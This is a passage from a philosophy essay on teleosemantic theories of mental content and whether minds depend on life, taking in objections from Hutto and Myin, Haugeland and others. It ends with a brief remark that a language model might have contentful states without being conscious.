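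Other teleosemanticists try to exclude simple organisms. Peter Schulte borrows Burge's own view that perception begins with *constancy mechanisms*. A mouse two meters away produces an image on the retina about half as tall as it does at one meter. A visual system with size constancy corrects for the distance, and so responds to the size of the mouse rather than the size of the image. Schulte proposes that a sensory state represents something only if the system that produces it has a mechanism of this kind. Patrick Butlin instead requires that one process in the consumer generate the behavior and a distinct process fit the behavior to the circumstances.

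Both conditions are compatible with selection determining content. So Burge's objection gives teleosemanticists a reason to say more about which states are representations, but not to give up their account of what representations are about.

Weak continuity says that some living things have no minds. This is false if every organism has contentful states and such states are enough for a mind. Defenders of weak continuity therefore have to deny, as Schulte and Butlin do, that every organism has contentful states, or hold that a mind requires more than content. The second option is reasonable in any case, because a single state that triggers a single response doesn't seem to amount to a mind, even if the state can be wrong.

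### Whether selection can produce truth

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that selection never produces content. They accept that evolution can direct a frog's states at flies, and that these states can fail to perform their function. But they think it doesn't follow that these states represent the world truly or falsely. On their view, simple minds are directed at things without having content, and content arises only with social practices, such as making claims. They would therefore reject the premise that minds need content.

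Mann and Pain reply that the objection treats content as just a correlation with a function added. That may describe some theories, such as Dretske's, but Millikan's doesn't start with a correlation. Tree rings match a tree's age whether or not anything uses them, whereas a bee's dance is *supposed* to match the location of food, because dancers and followers evolved together. Whether the dance matches that location explains whether the followers succeed. Mann and Pain ask what else a truth condition would have to do, and find that several critics don't say. They suspect that much of the dispute is about words.

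John Haugeland makes the objection more definite with an example. Suppose most of the poisonous butterflies in a certain place are yellow, and a species of bird has evolved to avoid yellow ones. Because of a limitation in their eyes, the birds also avoid a harmless butterfly with red and green stripes. Haugeland argues that we can't say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because every normal bird responds this way and biology can only count an individual as abnormal compared with its species.

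Teleosemantics has a better answer to this than Haugeland allows. It doesn't define error as a departure from what is usual, so a whole species can be wrong. Avoiding yellow butterflies kept the birds' ancestors from being poisoned, while avoiding striped ones only made them miss meals. On Millikan's theory, the signal plausibly means that there is something poisonous, so it is false whenever a striped butterfly causes it. On Neander's theory, it is false because the visual system was selected for responding to yellow and not to stripes.

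Hutto and Myin also require that a contentful state represent its object in a particular way. Someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are the planet Venus. They argue that selection can't explain this, because whatever helped an animal deal with Venus under one description would have helped it under the other. Mann and Pain answer that a theory of content needn't explain it. Millikan thinks we can solve such puzzles without supposing that thoughts present their objects in different ways.

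This answer depends on a controversial view about human thought. But even if Millikan is wrong about Venus, the bee's dance could still be true or false. At worst, teleosemantics would explain one feature of our beliefs, and a different theory would have to explain another. If that theory appealed to social practices, as Hutto and Myin's does, having the second feature would require taking part in them, but content still wouldn't require metabolism.

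### Intelligence and feeling

What a mind requires beyond content depends on what we mean by "mind". *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defines intelligence by what a system can do, so an ant that learns to find its way home across a desert is intelligent. If having a mind means being intelligent in this sense, contentful states can help explain how a system does what it does. The definition doesn't require the system to be alive.

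The possibility of a conscious Swampman with no contentful states suggests that content and consciousness may have separate sources. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson looks for the source of feeling in life itself. He asks whether feeling is an activity of every organism, as one might expect if living things are always responding to what is good or bad for them. He finds the idea plausible but admits that responding differently to good and bad conditions isn't the same as feeling good or bad. For example, a bacterium can swim toward sugar without enjoying it. He also finds the case for the rival view, that only animals feel, inconclusive.

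If consciousness turned out to require a living body, mind in the fullest sense would depend on life, but teleosemantics would not be the reason. A functionalist could accept this too. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* holds that a functionalist can doubt that minds could be made of almost anything. One possible reason for doubt is that other materials may be unable to do some of the things a living brain does. If consciousness does require a living body, a language model could still have states about Canberra, and be right or wrong about it, without being conscious.
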